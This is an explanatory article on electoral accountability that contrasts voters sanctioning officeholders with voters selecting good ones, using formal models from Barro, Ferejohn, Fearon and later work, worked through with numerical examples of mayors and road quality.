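# Electoral accountability: punishing bad officeholders or selecting good ones

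## Elections as a way to control people who hold power

Electoral accountability is the control that voters have over officeholders because they can re-elect or remove them. It can work in two ways. The threat of removal can make incumbents behave better than they otherwise would, whatever their character, which political scientists call sanctioning. Voters can also keep good incumbents and remove bad ones, so that better people hold office, which is called selection. The everyday phrase "holding politicians to account" covers both, but a voter who wants to punish and a voter who wants to choose the best person will sometimes vote differently.

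In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) calls A accountable to B if A is understood to have an obligation to act in some way on B's behalf, and if formal or informal rules give B the power to punish or reward A for what she does in that role. Employees are accountable to employers in this sense, chief executives to their boards, and boards to their stockholders. Economists call A the agent and B the principal. In an election, the officeholder is the agent and the voter is the principal. Fearon adds that elections are more complicated because there are many voters, and courts or other elected officials may also have the power to punish the same politician.

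By this definition, a mayor who steals but has to face the voters next spring is accountable, while a mayor who serves the town well out of conscience but whom nobody can remove is not. The definition specifies who has power over whom, but not how far that power leads the agent to do what the principal would want.

### Lazy, dishonest or unlucky

Suppose a mayor's main job is to maintain the roads, and they are full of holes at the end of his term. He may have been lazy and never checked on the contractors. He may have been dishonest and given the work to a cousin, who laid the asphalt too thin and shared the savings with him. Economists call such gains from office, made at voters' expense, rents. Or he may have been unlucky, and the winter would have broken any surface. Voters can see the holes but have to guess the cause.

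The voter cannot see everything the mayor does. Economists speak of moral hazard when an agent can act against the principal's interest because the principal cannot fully observe his actions. Politicians also differ in lasting ability and motive, which economists call their type. The voter cannot judge a politician's type from his appearance or a campaign leaflet, and economists call this problem adverse selection. The two problems are easy to confuse because words like "lazy" cover both. A mayor may neglect his work for one term because he thinks nobody is watching, or he may neglect his work in any job. Better supervision might correct the first kind of neglect, but the town would need another mayor to fix the second.

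Luck makes it harder for voters to judge both an officeholder's conduct and their type. If winters never varied, potholes would show that the mayor was at fault in one or the other. Because winters do vary, potholes may instead be the result of a harsh one.

Private employers have a range of tools for such problems. The Nobel Prize's *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, gives the example of employment contracts that reward good performance. Voters have no such contract with a mayor and cannot, for instance, pay him for each mile of road in good condition. They can only keep or replace him, on dates fixed by law. Their control over him therefore depends heavily on their retention rule, the rule by which they decide, from what they have seen, whether he stays.

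Voters can follow a strict retention rule and remove any mayor whose town has bad roads. They can also follow a comparative rule and remove him only if the roads are worse than those of the next town, which had the same winter. The rule can also change with time in office. In *Political accountability under moral hazard*, Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos model voters and politicians as principal and agent. They find that when moral hazard is a real constraint, the best rule for voters changes re-election incentives over a politician's career. Under that rule, first-term politicians work the hardest and are among the easiest to unseat.

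### Two purposes and one vote

The thought that a constitution has two jobs to do with its rulers is at least as old as the American one. James Madison, in *The Federalist 57*, wrote that it should first find rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions for "keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. The *New York Packet* printed the essay on 19 February 1788, during the fight over ratifying the Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but scholars generally give it to Madison.)

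Madison was answering the charge that members of the new House of Representatives would come from the class with the least sympathy for ordinary people. His reply used both selection and sanctioning. On selection, he argued that people chosen by their fellow citizens will in general have some of the qualities that got them chosen. He added that they will feel grateful, and that their pride will attach them to a form of government that honours them. But he thought all of this "very insufficient without the restraint of frequent elections". Elections would restrain members through sanctioning, because members would have to look ahead to the day when their power ended and voters reviewed how they had used it. They would then return to their former level unless they had earned another term.

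When Madison recommends a "limitation of the term of appointments", he means short terms with the possibility of re-election. A modern reader could mistake this for a term limit, which bars re-election after a set number of terms and so removes the threat he was relying on.

Madison treated the two aims as compatible. Voters would elect good people, who would continue to behave well because they faced another election. But that next election is also a choice between candidates. In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999) treat selecting good candidates and threatening bad officeholders as separate reasons why a government might represent its citizens, and they argue that a voter has only one vote with which to do both.

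Holding officeholders to a standard and choosing the best candidate can require different votes. Suppose a mayor is able and honest, everyone knows it, and the roads are bad because of the winter. A voter who cares only about the next four years should keep him, but doing so relaxes the standard, and later mayors will learn that voters forgive bad roads. Now suppose instead that the mayor is mediocre but worked hard because he feared dismissal, that the roads are fine, and that a plainly better candidate is running against him. To get the better mayor, the voter has to remove one who did exactly what she demanded, and the next mediocre mayor may well see less reason to work hard.

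The first of these cases also shows why a threat can fail to deter. A threat is credible only if the principal would still want to carry it out when the time came. Voters may say in January that they will dismiss any mayor whose roads fail, but if they would rather keep the current mayor in November, and he can foresee this, he has little to fear. Fearon bases an argument about the limits of sanctioning on this problem.

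Punishing bad officeholders and selecting good ones can lead to the same vote. If bad roads are strong evidence that a mayor is a bad type, a voter who wants to punish him and a voter who wants the best mayor will both vote him out. How strong the evidence is depends on how often bad mayors produce good roads, which depends on what they think voters will do.

### A worked example

The University of Chicago's *Influence over Elected Officials*, a set of lecture slides, presents a model of this circle that can be solved by hand. The model has two terms of office with an election between them. A share $p$ of politicians are good types, who always deliver a good result. The others are bad types, who deliver one with a probability equal to their effort $e$, a number between 0 and 1 that the voter cannot observe. Effort lowers a politician's payoff by $e^2$, and winning the election raises it by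 $B$. No election follows the second term, so bad types make no effort in it and only good types deliver a good result. The voter knows this, so she votes for the candidate more likely to be a good type.

Suppose there are a hundred towns, 40% of politicians are good types, and $B = 1$. Voters re-elect a mayor when the roads are good and dismiss him when they are bad. A bad mayor who makes effort $e$ then wins with probability $e$ and has a net payoff of $e - e^2$. This payoff is highest at an effort of 0.5, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.24 at 0.4 or 0.6. In general, his best effort is $B/2$.

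So all 40 good mayors have good roads, and so do 30 of the 60 bad ones. What should a voter conclude when she looks out at a sound road? Seventy towns have one, and in 40 of the 70 the mayor is a good type. Before she looked, the chance that her mayor was a good type was 40%; now it is 57%. This step is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence: take all the cases that fit the evidence, and ask in what share of them the belief is true. In symbols,

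$$\Pr(\text{good type} \mid \text{good roads}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)e} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

In the 30 towns with bad roads the chance is zero, because in this model good types never fail.

A challenger comes from the same pool as the incumbent did and has a 40% chance of being a good type. A mayor with good roads has a 57% chance, so the voter should keep him, and she should dismiss a mayor with bad roads. This is the retention rule she started from. The mayor's effort and the voter's rule are best responses to each other. Game theorists call such a pair of plans an equilibrium, which means that neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. An equilibrium may be unfair or inefficient, and there may be more than one. It is a prediction about where people will end up if each of them understands what the other is doing.

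John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for the ideas used here. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credits Nash with the analysis of equilibrium, Harsanyi with the analysis of games in which players lack information about one another, and Selten with a way to exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats. The voter's threat in the example is credible by Selten's standard. When she finds holes in the road, she knows that the officeholder is a bad type, and she wants him gone for the sake of the next term, whether or not she also wants to punish him for the last one.

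In the example, sanctioning gives 30 more towns good roads in the first term, and selection gives 12 more towns good roads in the second. Without an election, bad mayors would make no effort, and 40 towns would have good roads in each term. With the election, 70 towns have good roads in the first term and 52 in the second. Those 52 towns are run by the 40 good mayors whom voters kept and the 12 good mayors among the 30 newcomers.

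### Four questions to ask of any case

Changing the numbers makes the election work better or worse. The changes that matter most correspond to questions one can ask wherever a principal can replace an agent.

The University of Chicago slides include a version in which the voter recognises a good result only with some probability $\pi$, which reduces a bad mayor's effort from $B/2$ to $\pi B/2$. If the voter misses one good result in five, effort in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Of the 40 good mayors, 8 also lose their posts because they now look like failures. A winter that ruined one well-kept road system in five would reduce good mayors' chances of re-election by the same amount.

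With this blurred view, a voter can no longer be sure that a mayor who seems to have failed is a bad type. Of about 49 such mayors, 8 (16%) are good. A challenger has a 40% chance of being good, so the voter's threat to remove the mayor is still credible, even though she knows she will sometimes remove a good mayor.

Bad types can pass as good ones if re-election is valuable enough. If voters again see clearly and the value of re-election rises from 1 to 1.6, bad mayors make an effort of 0.8, and 88 towns have good roads in the first term instead of 70. But a good road is now weaker evidence, since only 45% of the mayors who have one are good types, and voters keep 48 bad mayors. In the second term, about 45 towns have good roads instead of 52. Across both terms, the towns still get more good results, roughly 133 instead of 122, with more sanctioning and less selection. At a value of 2, every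 bad mayor makes the full effort, so voters can't learn a mayor's type from the roads, which game theorists call pooling.

The quality of challengers also affects how well elections control mayors. So far the challenger has been as likely as anyone else to be a good type. Suppose instead that only 10% of challengers are good, perhaps because able people in these towns have stopped running, while voters still have the blurred view and re-election is worth 1. A mayor who seems to have failed is a good type with probability 16%, higher than the challenger's 10%, so the voters keep him. Bad mayors can foresee this and stop making any effort. The voters can foresee that too, but they still keep a mayor who seems to have failed, because the probability that he is a good type only falls to 12%. Elections are still held in all hundred towns, but every incumbent wins, and 60 of the mayors do nothing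 about the roads.

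## Barro and Ferejohn on voters who dismiss incumbents below a set standard

In the last of the hundred-town examples, voters kept idle mayors because the challengers were likely to be even worse. Barro's and Ferejohn's models, which began the formal study of electoral control, avoid this problem by assuming that all politicians have the same abilities and goals. Voters therefore gain nothing by choosing one politician over another. Elections can help them only through sanctioning, and the models show how much the threat of dismissal can achieve by itself.

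### Barro's officeholder and his last term

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) describes an officeholder who gains from public spending. He overpays contractors, and they return part of the money as campaign contributions, work for his law firm or the promise of a job. These gains grow with the budget, so he wants a larger budget than his constituents do. The constituents have identical tastes and tax bills, so they agree on the budget's size, and they can see what he spends. They set a spending limit and re-elect him if he stays within it.

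Suppose the officeholder wants to serve this term and one more. In the second term he will take as much as he can, because no election follows it. In the first, he can either take the maximum and return to private life, or stay within the voters' limit and get the second term, with its salary and unrestrained rents. Voters can tighten the limit until the rents he gives up now almost equal what the second term is worth to him today. If his salary equals what he could earn elsewhere, they have to leave him a share $1 - e^{-r\tau}$ of the maximum rents in the first term, where $r$ is his yearly discount rate and $\tau$ is the length of a term in years. At a discount rate of 5%, that share is 18% with four-year terms. It falls to just under 10% with two-year terms, because his reward for restraint comes sooner. A higher salary also improves control because he has more to lose, and Barro concludes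 that the public will generally want to pay more than the minimum needed to fill the post.

In Barro's solution the same limit works in every term except the last, however many terms remain. In the last term the officeholder takes everything. Barro mentions two remedies. One is a pension that depends on conduct in the final term, an idea he takes from Gary Becker and George Stigler. The other is a political party that rewards good conduct with a later appointment. Without some such remedy he thinks restrictions on tenure undesirable, because they make last terms more frequent. (American governors whom a term limit bars from running again are officeholders of this kind.)

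Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, objected that voters cannot control officeholders in any term if the last one is known in advance. Suppose every mayor serves at most three terms. At the election before the third, voters know that the incumbent will take all he can if re-elected. A newcomer still has elections ahead of him and should behave better, so voters prefer the newcomer however well the incumbent has behaved. The incumbent can foresee that nothing he does in his second term will win him a third, so he takes all he can in the second. Voters can foresee that too, so they have no reason to give him a second term, and he has no re-election to work for in his first.

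Barro saw part of this problem, observing in a footnote that voters who prefer candidates with longer careers ahead of them may find it harder to judge incumbents on their records. But his solution assumes that voters do so even when the next term is the incumbent's last.

Ferejohn avoids a last term by assuming that elections continue forever. He suggests thinking of the competitors as parties, which outlive their members and must find their own ways to discipline those about to retire.

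### A mayor who knows more than the voter

Ferejohn's other change is that the voter cannot see the officeholder's conduct, only results that depend partly on luck. Barro's voters see the conduct itself, so they can demand restraint up to the point where the officeholder barely prefers to stay in office.

In the example of the mayor and his roads, each term has four steps. The mayor first sees the conditions $\theta$, a number that is high after a mild winter and low after a harsh one. He then chooses his effort $a$. The voter sees the state of the roads, which is the product $a\theta$, but not $a$ or $\theta$ separately. A result of 0.3 could mean an effort of 0.3 in the mildest winter, with $\theta = 1$, or an effort of 0.6 in a winter with $\theta = 0.5$. Finally, she re-elects the mayor if the result reaches her standard $K$, and otherwise replaces him with someone identical.

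The mayor gains nothing by doing better than the standard, and he gains nothing by doing better than zero if he is going to miss it. His only sensible choices are therefore an effort of exactly $K/\theta$ or no effort. Suppose that effort $a$ costs him $a$, that holding office for a term is worth $W$ to him, and that a mayor who loses never returns. Write $V$ for everything he can expect from office at the start of a term, and $\delta$ for his discount factor, the value today of one unit next term. He makes the effort if

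$$W - \frac{K}{\theta} + \delta V \;\ge\; W, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \theta \;\ge\; \theta^* = \frac{K}{\delta V}.$$

The incumbent already has the salary and comforts of the current term, so they appear on both sides of the comparison and drop out. He weighs the effort of meeting the standard against the value of future terms. In a winter worse than $\theta^*$, he gives up, although he could have saved his job by working harder.

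This is why a standard can be too high as well as too low. Suppose that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that future office is worth $\delta V = 1.04$ to the mayor today. If the voter sets a standard of 0.2, 81% of mayors meet it, but she gets only 0.16 on average. If she sets it at 0.9, only the 14% of mayors who had an exceptionally mild winter meet it and the rest do nothing, so she averages 0.12. Above 1.04 no mayor tries. In general, her average result is the standard $K$ times the share of mayors who meet it, or $K(1 - K/\delta V)$, which is largest when $K$ is half of $\delta V$. Half of all mayors then keep their jobs. Ferejohn finds that this share doesn't depend on how valuable office is or how patient the mayor is, because the voter raises her standard in proportion to what future office is worth to him.

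The value of future office depends in turn on the standard, so the two have to be found together. Let $W = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$. A mayor gets 1 from the current term and has a one-half chance of going on to another, which is worth $0.9V$ today. The effort needed to meet the standard costs him $K \ln 2$, or about $0.69K$, on average over good and bad winters. So

$$V = 1 + 0.45V - 0.69K \qquad\text{and}\qquad K = 0.45V,$$

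which gives $V \approx 1.16$ and $K \approx 0.52$. The voter's average result is about 0.26. If she could observe effort, she could simply demand an effort of 0.9 every term, which the mayor would just be willing to make, and get an average result of 0.45. Because she can't, she gets less, and she also dismisses half of her mayors for bad winters.

### Ferejohn's error

Gieczewski and Li (2024), in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, a comment that borrows Ferejohn's title, show that a voter in this model can do better than the constant standard, which readers had taken to be the best option for nearly four decades. They correct one step in Ferejohn's mathematics and keep his assumptions, except for a ceiling of 1 on effort in this special case. That ceiling would have held the constant standard at 0.5.

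Ferejohn looked for the best standard for a given term by asking how the voter's payoff changes when she raises that standard a little, holding the value of future office fixed. This is right for a mayor serving that term, who is looking ahead to later terms whose standards have not changed, but it is wrong for earlier terms. A first-term mayor works to reach the second term, and a harsh standard in that term makes it less worth reaching.

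Suppose the voter in the example lowers the standard from 0.52 to 0.50 in the second term only. Her expected result in that term falls by about 0.0005. The loss is small because 0.52 was the best standard for that term alone, and near the best standard, having fewer failures nearly makes up for the poorer roads. But the easier second term is worth more to the mayor, so in his first term he keeps trying in slightly worse winters than before. This raises her expected result in the first term by about 0.0035.

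The same reasoning applies more strongly to later terms, because an incumbent can look forward to leniency in the tenth term during all nine before it. Gieczewski and Li prove that in this example the best standard falls from each term to the next. Their formulas give the following path.

| Term | Standard $K$ | Incumbents who survive |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59 | 50% |
| Second | 0.47 | 62% |
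| Third | 0.42 | 66% |
| In the long run | 0.40 | 68% |

The first standard is higher than Ferejohn's 0.52. A mayor who expects easier terms later has more to lose, so the voter can demand more of him at the start. Over time, the mayor becomes more likely to be reelected, both because the standard is easier to meet and because each further term is worth more to him, so he tries harder to stay.

The voter's average result, with later terms discounted, rises from about 0.26 to 0.28. Most of that gain comes from setting a lower standard rather than letting it fall over time, since a constant standard of 0.43 would already bring her about 0.275. The correction matters more for the model's predictions about careers. In Ferejohn's version turnover stays the same forever, while in the corrected one it falls, even though the town, the voter and the politicians haven't changed. Gieczewski and Li compare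 this to "democratic fatigue", a decline in accountability that people usually regard as a loss for voters, although voters in their model are better off for it.

They also say the constant standard would be correct if the voter could bind herself to a standard at the start of each term, but only for that term. She would then choose 0.52 every time, because when she sets the standard for the tenth term, the first nine are over and she has no reason to consider how that standard affected the mayor's efforts in them. Ferejohn, however, had wanted to give voters no power to bind themselves.

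### Job security as payment for early effort

In Gieczewski and Li's solution, the standard depends on the date, not on who holds office. A newcomer elected in the tenth term faces the same lenient standard as a mayor who has served since the first. This follows from Ferejohn's restriction, which they keep, that the voter looks only at results from the current term. Acharya and colleagues instead let voters consider an incumbent's whole record, so each politician has to earn leniency.

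Conditions in their model are either good or bad, and in bad conditions the politician fails whatever he does. He can make any effort up to a fixed maximum. If he is patient enough relative to how burdensome he finds effort, he makes full effort under a constant rule whenever conditions are good, and voters can do no better. Otherwise, the best rule rewards effort in early terms with job security in later ones.

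An example is a politician whose discount factor is 0.6 and for whom the burden of full effort equals 0.9 of the value of a term in office. Under the best constant rule, he makes only two-thirds of full effort, because he would rather lose office than do more. Acharya and colleagues' formulas can be used to work out the best rule of any kind. Under that rule, he makes full effort in his first term if conditions are good, and voters dismiss him if he fails. After one success, he again makes full effort, but voters dismiss him for a failure with a probability of only 17%. If he fails and stays, he starts again as if newly elected. After two successes in a row, he keeps his job even if he fails, and voters ask for about a fifth of full effort. After a third success, he has office for life and makes no effort.

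At the first election, voters have reason to want a politician who will end up idle and never be removed, because his later idleness rewards his earlier work. They demand little of him in those later years only if he has earned it.

When those years come, the voters will be tempted to break their promise. The promise is credible in the strict sense, since there is an equilibrium in which voters who break it get only politicians who do nothing, and replace each of them in turn. But voters might reasonably hope to agree with the next politician on something better. Acharya and colleagues therefore also study voters who will not accept prospects below some minimum. The best rule then limits job security, so that even the most secure incumbent has to make some effort and becomes less secure when he fails. The rest of the career is much as before. A fixed term limit is a worse way to prevent entrenchment,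 because a politician in his last permitted term has no reason to work.

A well-paid job outside politics can take the place of the idle years. If a successful incumbent leaves for one, a private employer rewards him, and the voters can start again with a newcomer who has yet to prove himself. But an incumbent who expects to leave soon cares less about keeping his office, so voters can offer him only a weaker incentive until he goes.

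Acharya and colleagues compare these careers with re-election rates in the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1984, and with rates in Norway and Britain. In all three countries, first-term members who run again are the most likely to lose, and the American rates change little after the first term. This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that members may also become safer because they gain seniority, learn the job or build a loyal following. Members who win their first re-election may also have been better from the start, which the model rules out by assuming that all politicians are identical.

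### What makes the threat stronger or weaker

Ferejohn drew other conclusions from his model, most of which do not depend on the constant standard. One is that voters have more control when office is worth more, as Barro had also found. In the example, doubling the value of a term doubles the standard a voter can set. If effort has a maximum, then once the mayor reaches it, any further increase in the value of office benefits only him.

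He also found that voters have less control when the losers of one election can expect to win office back. The example has so far assumed that a defeated mayor never returns. In a strict two-party system, the losing party returns as soon as the winner is voted out, so defeat only puts it in opposition for a time. If return is certain, Ferejohn's constant standard in the example falls from 0.52 to about 0.34. He concludes that voters do better with many small parties, or by holding individual candidates responsible and never re-electing anyone who governed in a bad period. His original proofs of both results relied on the faulty step, but Gieczewski and Li supply new ones in their online appendix, under somewhat narrower conditions. They show that voters are better off when return to office is impossible than when there is a small chance of it, which leaves the strict two-party case open.

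Divisions among voters have a much larger effect. Suppose a town has three neighbourhoods of equal size, and each will vote for the mayor if he repairs at least ten of its streets. He needs two of the three to win, so he repairs ten streets in each of two neighbourhoods and ignores the third. Residents of the third would do better to ask for nine streets, since the mayor would then serve them and drop one of the others. The neighbourhood he drops can then ask for eight. As long as anyone is asking for something, those left out gain by asking for less. Ferejohn proves that in the only equilibrium, everybody asks for nothing and the mayor does nothing.

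A challenger cannot credibly offer the neighbourhoods a better deal, because nothing binds him to his promises, and once in office he would face the same divided voters and behave as the incumbent does. In Ferejohn's model, challengers help voters only by being available to replace the incumbent.

Voters avoid this problem if they all judge the mayor by the roads of the whole town. He can no longer win a majority with little effort by favouring some streets over others, and the voters have as much control over him as a single voter would. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, and Ferejohn suggests that his result may help explain why surveys find so much of it. The town still has to agree on a measure, and each neighbourhood may prefer one that favours its own streets. Candidates will also try to tempt groups of voters away from any measure the town adopts.

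### Why the voter can carry out the threat

Ferejohn insists that voters cannot bind themselves in advance, so their threat to dismiss an incumbent has to be credible. It is credible in this model only because the voter is equally well off whether she keeps the mayor or removes him, and so can follow any rule she likes. Gieczewski and Li explain why she is indifferent. The state of the roads this term is already settled, so dismissal cannot change it. The challenger is identical to the mayor, so switching would not give her a less able or less honest one. And later officeholders will respond to the standards they expect to face during their own terms, whatever she does now.

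Because the voter is indifferent, bad rules are as credible as good ones. A voter who always re-elects the mayor, or always dismisses him, also does nothing against her own interest, but under either rule her mayors never work. Ferejohn picks the rule that serves the voter best and assumes that she and the mayor both expect her to follow it. Once the error is corrected, his standard therefore gives voters the most they could achieve by punishing mayors based on results from the current term, but the model gives no reason to think that actual voters would arrive at it.

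Voters also stop being indifferent once they know the mayor is even slightly better than his challenger. Fearon's argument about the limits of sanctioning starts from this point. However, *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) shows that differences between politicians can also help voters in the long run, by letting them settle on a good one.

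## Fearon on why voters cannot commit to punishing

In Ferejohn's model, a voter can carry out any threat she makes, because replacing one mayor with an identical one leaves her no worse off. Fearon keeps the hidden conduct and the luck but assumes that politicians differ. Good types want what the voter wants and pursue it without supervision, while bad types want something else. The model has two terms with one election between them, as in the hundred towns.

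No election follows the second term, so the voter needs to judge only whether the incumbent or the challenger is more likely to be a good type. The first term is over, and its results matter to her only as evidence about the incumbent. Fearon concludes that voters should focus completely on which candidate "is more likely to be principled and share the public's preferences".

### The standard she would promise and the one she would apply

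Suppose inspectors score each town's roads out of 100. Roads average 70 under a good mayor and 50 under a bad one. Weather shifts the scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the average. Half of all politicians, including challengers, are good types. Voters set their standard at 60 because any score above that is more likely under a good mayor than a bad one, which makes the mayor more likely to be good than the challenger.

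A lower standard would give bad mayors more reason to work. A little extra effort helps a mayor most when he is equally likely to win or lose, which for a mayor who averages 50 happens at a standard of 50. Raising his average by one point would then increase his chance of re-election by 4.0 percentage points, compared with only 2.4 at a standard of 60, where he will probably lose anyway. A voter who cared mainly about effort would therefore like to promise him a standard near 50. But if the roads then scored 55, the chance that he was a good type would be only 27%, and she would want to replace him. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to believe her promise.

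The voter in that case cannot commit to being lenient, while voters in the hundred towns with weak challengers cannot commit to being strict. In those towns, 40 mayors were good types but only 10% of challengers were, and voters missed one good result in five. If voters could commit to dismissing every mayor who seemed to have failed, bad mayors would exert an effort of 0.4, and 64 towns would have good roads in the first term instead of 40. Voters would then dismiss about 49 mayors, 8 of them good, and only about 5 of the replacements would be good, so 37 towns would have good roads in the second term instead of 40. Over both terms, the promise would produce about 21 more good results. Voters in every town would want to make it before the first term, but those whose mayor seemed to have failed would want to break it at the election.

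Even if the candidates differ only slightly, a voter has no reason to punish the incumbent when doing so would leave her worse off, because the effort she wanted to encourage is already in the past.

### Two successes and a failure

The same conflict can arise over a longer career. Suppose mayors can serve many terms, good types succeed in each term with probability 0.8 and bad types with probability 0.4, and half the pool is good. A mayor succeeds twice and then fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is a good type is

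$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.064}{0.112} \approx 0.57.$$

For a challenger, it is 0.5. The mayor will succeed next term with probability 0.63 and a challenger with probability 0.60, so the voter keeps the mayor. A rule that punished every failure would require her to replace him with a challenger who is less likely to succeed.

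The calculation is easier with odds, the chance that he is good divided by the chance that he is bad. They start at 1. Each success doubles them, because good types succeed twice as often as bad ones, and each failure divides them by three, because bad types fail three times as often. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the voter keeps him if

$$2^s > 3^f.$$

Voters remove a mayor who fails in his first term or after only one success, but they re-elect a mayor who fails after two successes.

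The success rates in this example are fixed. If a mayor could choose how hard to work, then after two early successes he would know that he was going to win the next election even if the roads fell apart, so that election would give him no reason to look after them. A failure would hurt him only by leaving him less protected at later elections.

### Fearon's evidence about what voters want

Fearon also argues that people's attitudes to politicians fit selection better than sanctioning. Many voters support term limits, even though they remove the threat of dismissal in the last term. Voters also tend to distrust politicians who seem desperate for office or who change position with the polls, and to admire those who stick to their principles. If voters relied on the threat of dismissal, they should like ambitious politicians, who have the most to lose. Fearon adds that members of the US Congress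 who are about to retire seem to vote much as they did before, as one would expect if voters had mostly chosen people who shared their views.

These observations have other explanations. A voter may support term limits because she thinks long service gives incumbents an unfair advantage over challengers. She may distrust a politician who follows the polls because she cannot tell what he will do when the polls change. Retiring members may vote as before because they care about their party or their next employer. The voters' attitudes suggest that many of them care about what a politician is like, but they can also want to punish him for a bad term.

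Fearon regards selection as the better account of elections if two conditions hold. First, voters must believe they can observe and interpret too little of what politicians do to control them well through repeated elections. Second, politicians must really differ, so that looking for a good one is worthwhile. But the first condition also makes selection harder. If a voter cannot tell whether the roads are good, or whether the mayor had anything to do with them, she can learn little about his type from his record. She would have to judge him by other signs, such as his character or the consistency of his views, which a bad type may be able to fake.

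### Looking able is a reason to work

Schwabe (2010), in *Essays on the Quality of Government*, writes that many political scientists had come to understand elections only as a way to select good politicians. He points out that selection and punishment partly support each other. When voters use results to identify good politicians, they re-elect those who produce good results, which gives bad politicians a reason to produce them too. In the first example of the hundred towns, voters cared only about the next term, and the election still led bad mayors to provide good roads in 30 more towns.

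This works even if the politician does not know her own type. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg 2017) describes a politician carrying out a new policy. She knows how hard she is working but not how good her idea is. Voters see neither and judge her by how the policy turns out. Politicians of both types make the same effort because they don't know which type they are.

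Suppose now that mayors in the towns with inspectors differ in ability and do not know how able they are. With the effort that voters expect, an able mayor's roads average 70 and a less able one's average 50. The voter again sets her standard at 60, and a new mayor has a 50% chance of re-election. If he slackens enough to lower his average by five points, his chance falls to 38%. The voter does not know that he slackened, so she takes the poorer roads as a sign that he is less able. He therefore does the work she expects so that she won't underrate him, even though she does not intend to punish anyone. She allows for the expected effort when she judges the score, so his work doesn't mislead her about his ability.

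Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, note that readers have taken Fearon to mean that elections cannot both select among politicians and punish low effort. They reply that the two are fully consistent when some politicians are tempted to slacken and others are not. In their model of American governors, good governors always work hard, and bad ones do so only if it can win them another term. A voter who dismisses an incumbent for poor results therefore punishes and selects at once, as in the first example of the hundred towns.

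This reply rebuts the claim that voters must choose between punishing and selecting, but the commitment problem remains. Fearon's good types are not tempted either, and neither are those in the hundred towns. Where challengers were weak, voters still kept mayors who seemed to have failed. A voter will dismiss a mayor for a failure only if it makes him look worse than his challenger, and she cannot make the rule stricter or more lenient to get more effort out of him.

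### When effort hides ability

The effort that elections produce can itself affect how well voters select. Ashworth and colleagues write $f(a, \theta)$ for the average result that a politician of type $\theta$ produces with effort $a$. What voters can learn depends on the gap between the able type $H$ and the less able type $L$ when both make the same effort:

$$D(a) = f(a, H) - f(a, L).$$

Effort and ability are substitutes if the gap in results between more and less able politicians shrinks as effort rises. Voters then learn less about a politician's ability from results when the politician works hard. If the gap grows with effort, the two are complements, and voters learn more.

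Their example is a politician's relationship with the bureaucracy. An able politician gets on well with officials, who work hard for her. Effort and ability are complements when a politician spends her effort designing an ambitious reform, because each extra hour achieves more if officials will put the design into practice. They are substitutes when she spends it monitoring officials, since an extra hour of monitoring achieves more for a less able politician, whose officials would otherwise neglect their work.

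In the towns with inspectors, suppose that harder work raises an able mayor's average from 70 to 72 and a less able mayor's from 50 to 62. The gap falls from 20 points to 10. The voter raises her standard from 60 to 67 but makes more mistakes. Only 69% of able mayors meet the standard, down from 84%, and more of the less able ones do. After the election, 60% of officeholders are able instead of 67%. The roads are better in the first term but worse in the second, when no mayor faces another election and ability matters most.

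Ashworth and colleagues show that this loss can outweigh the gain, so that voters end up worse off when politicians work harder. This can happen only when effort and ability are substitutes. When they are complements, harder work in the first term also helps voters choose, so voters are always better off.

Harder work by mayors can lead voters to accept poorer results. Suppose that 40% of incumbents are able but only 10% of challengers are. The voter then needs strong evidence against a mayor before she will dismiss him. When the gap in results between able and less able mayors is wider, she dismisses him for a score below 51. A narrower gap makes a low score weaker evidence about his ability, so she keeps him unless it falls below 49. Her standard drops even though mayors are working harder and roads are better on average. Ashworth and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to take a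 lenient standard as a sign that elections give politicians little reason to work.

They also find that two societies with the same institutions can differ in how hard their officeholders work. In a town where everyone expects harder work, able and less able mayors both score close to the standard, and one extra point adds 3.5 percentage points to a mayor's chance of re-election. Where everyone expects less work, both score further from the standard, and an extra point adds only 2.4 percentage points. If the burden of effort on mayors is in the right range, either expectation can be self-fulfilling. The first town gets more effort, but the second is better at choosing able mayors.

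### Standards that depend on reputation

Schwabe accepts Fearon's argument within Fearon's model but identifies two assumptions it depends on. One is that everybody knows which term is an incumbent's last. This suits an office with a two-term limit but not the US Congress, whose members can run as often as they like. The other is that good types perform better than bad types even without an election to motivate them. Schwabe finds this natural if types differ in honesty or in what they want, but less so if they differ in competence. A competent mayor who makes no effort may leave the roads no better than an incompetent one.

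He drops both assumptions. In his model, elections continue indefinitely, and competent politicians can improve results only through effort they would rather avoid. Incompetent politicians cannot improve results at all. A politician's reputation is the probability voters assign to his being competent. How well he will do next term depends on both his reputation and how hard he is expected to work, so the candidate with the better reputation is no longer necessarily the better choice.

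Schwabe proves that, under these assumptions, no rule based on reputation alone can get competent politicians to make an effort. Suppose voters re-elect every mayor whose reputation is high enough. A mayor with an excellent reputation can survive a bad term, so he has little reason to work. Voters might then do better with an unknown who is still trying to build a reputation. But if they elect the unknown instead, an excellent reputation is no longer worth working for.

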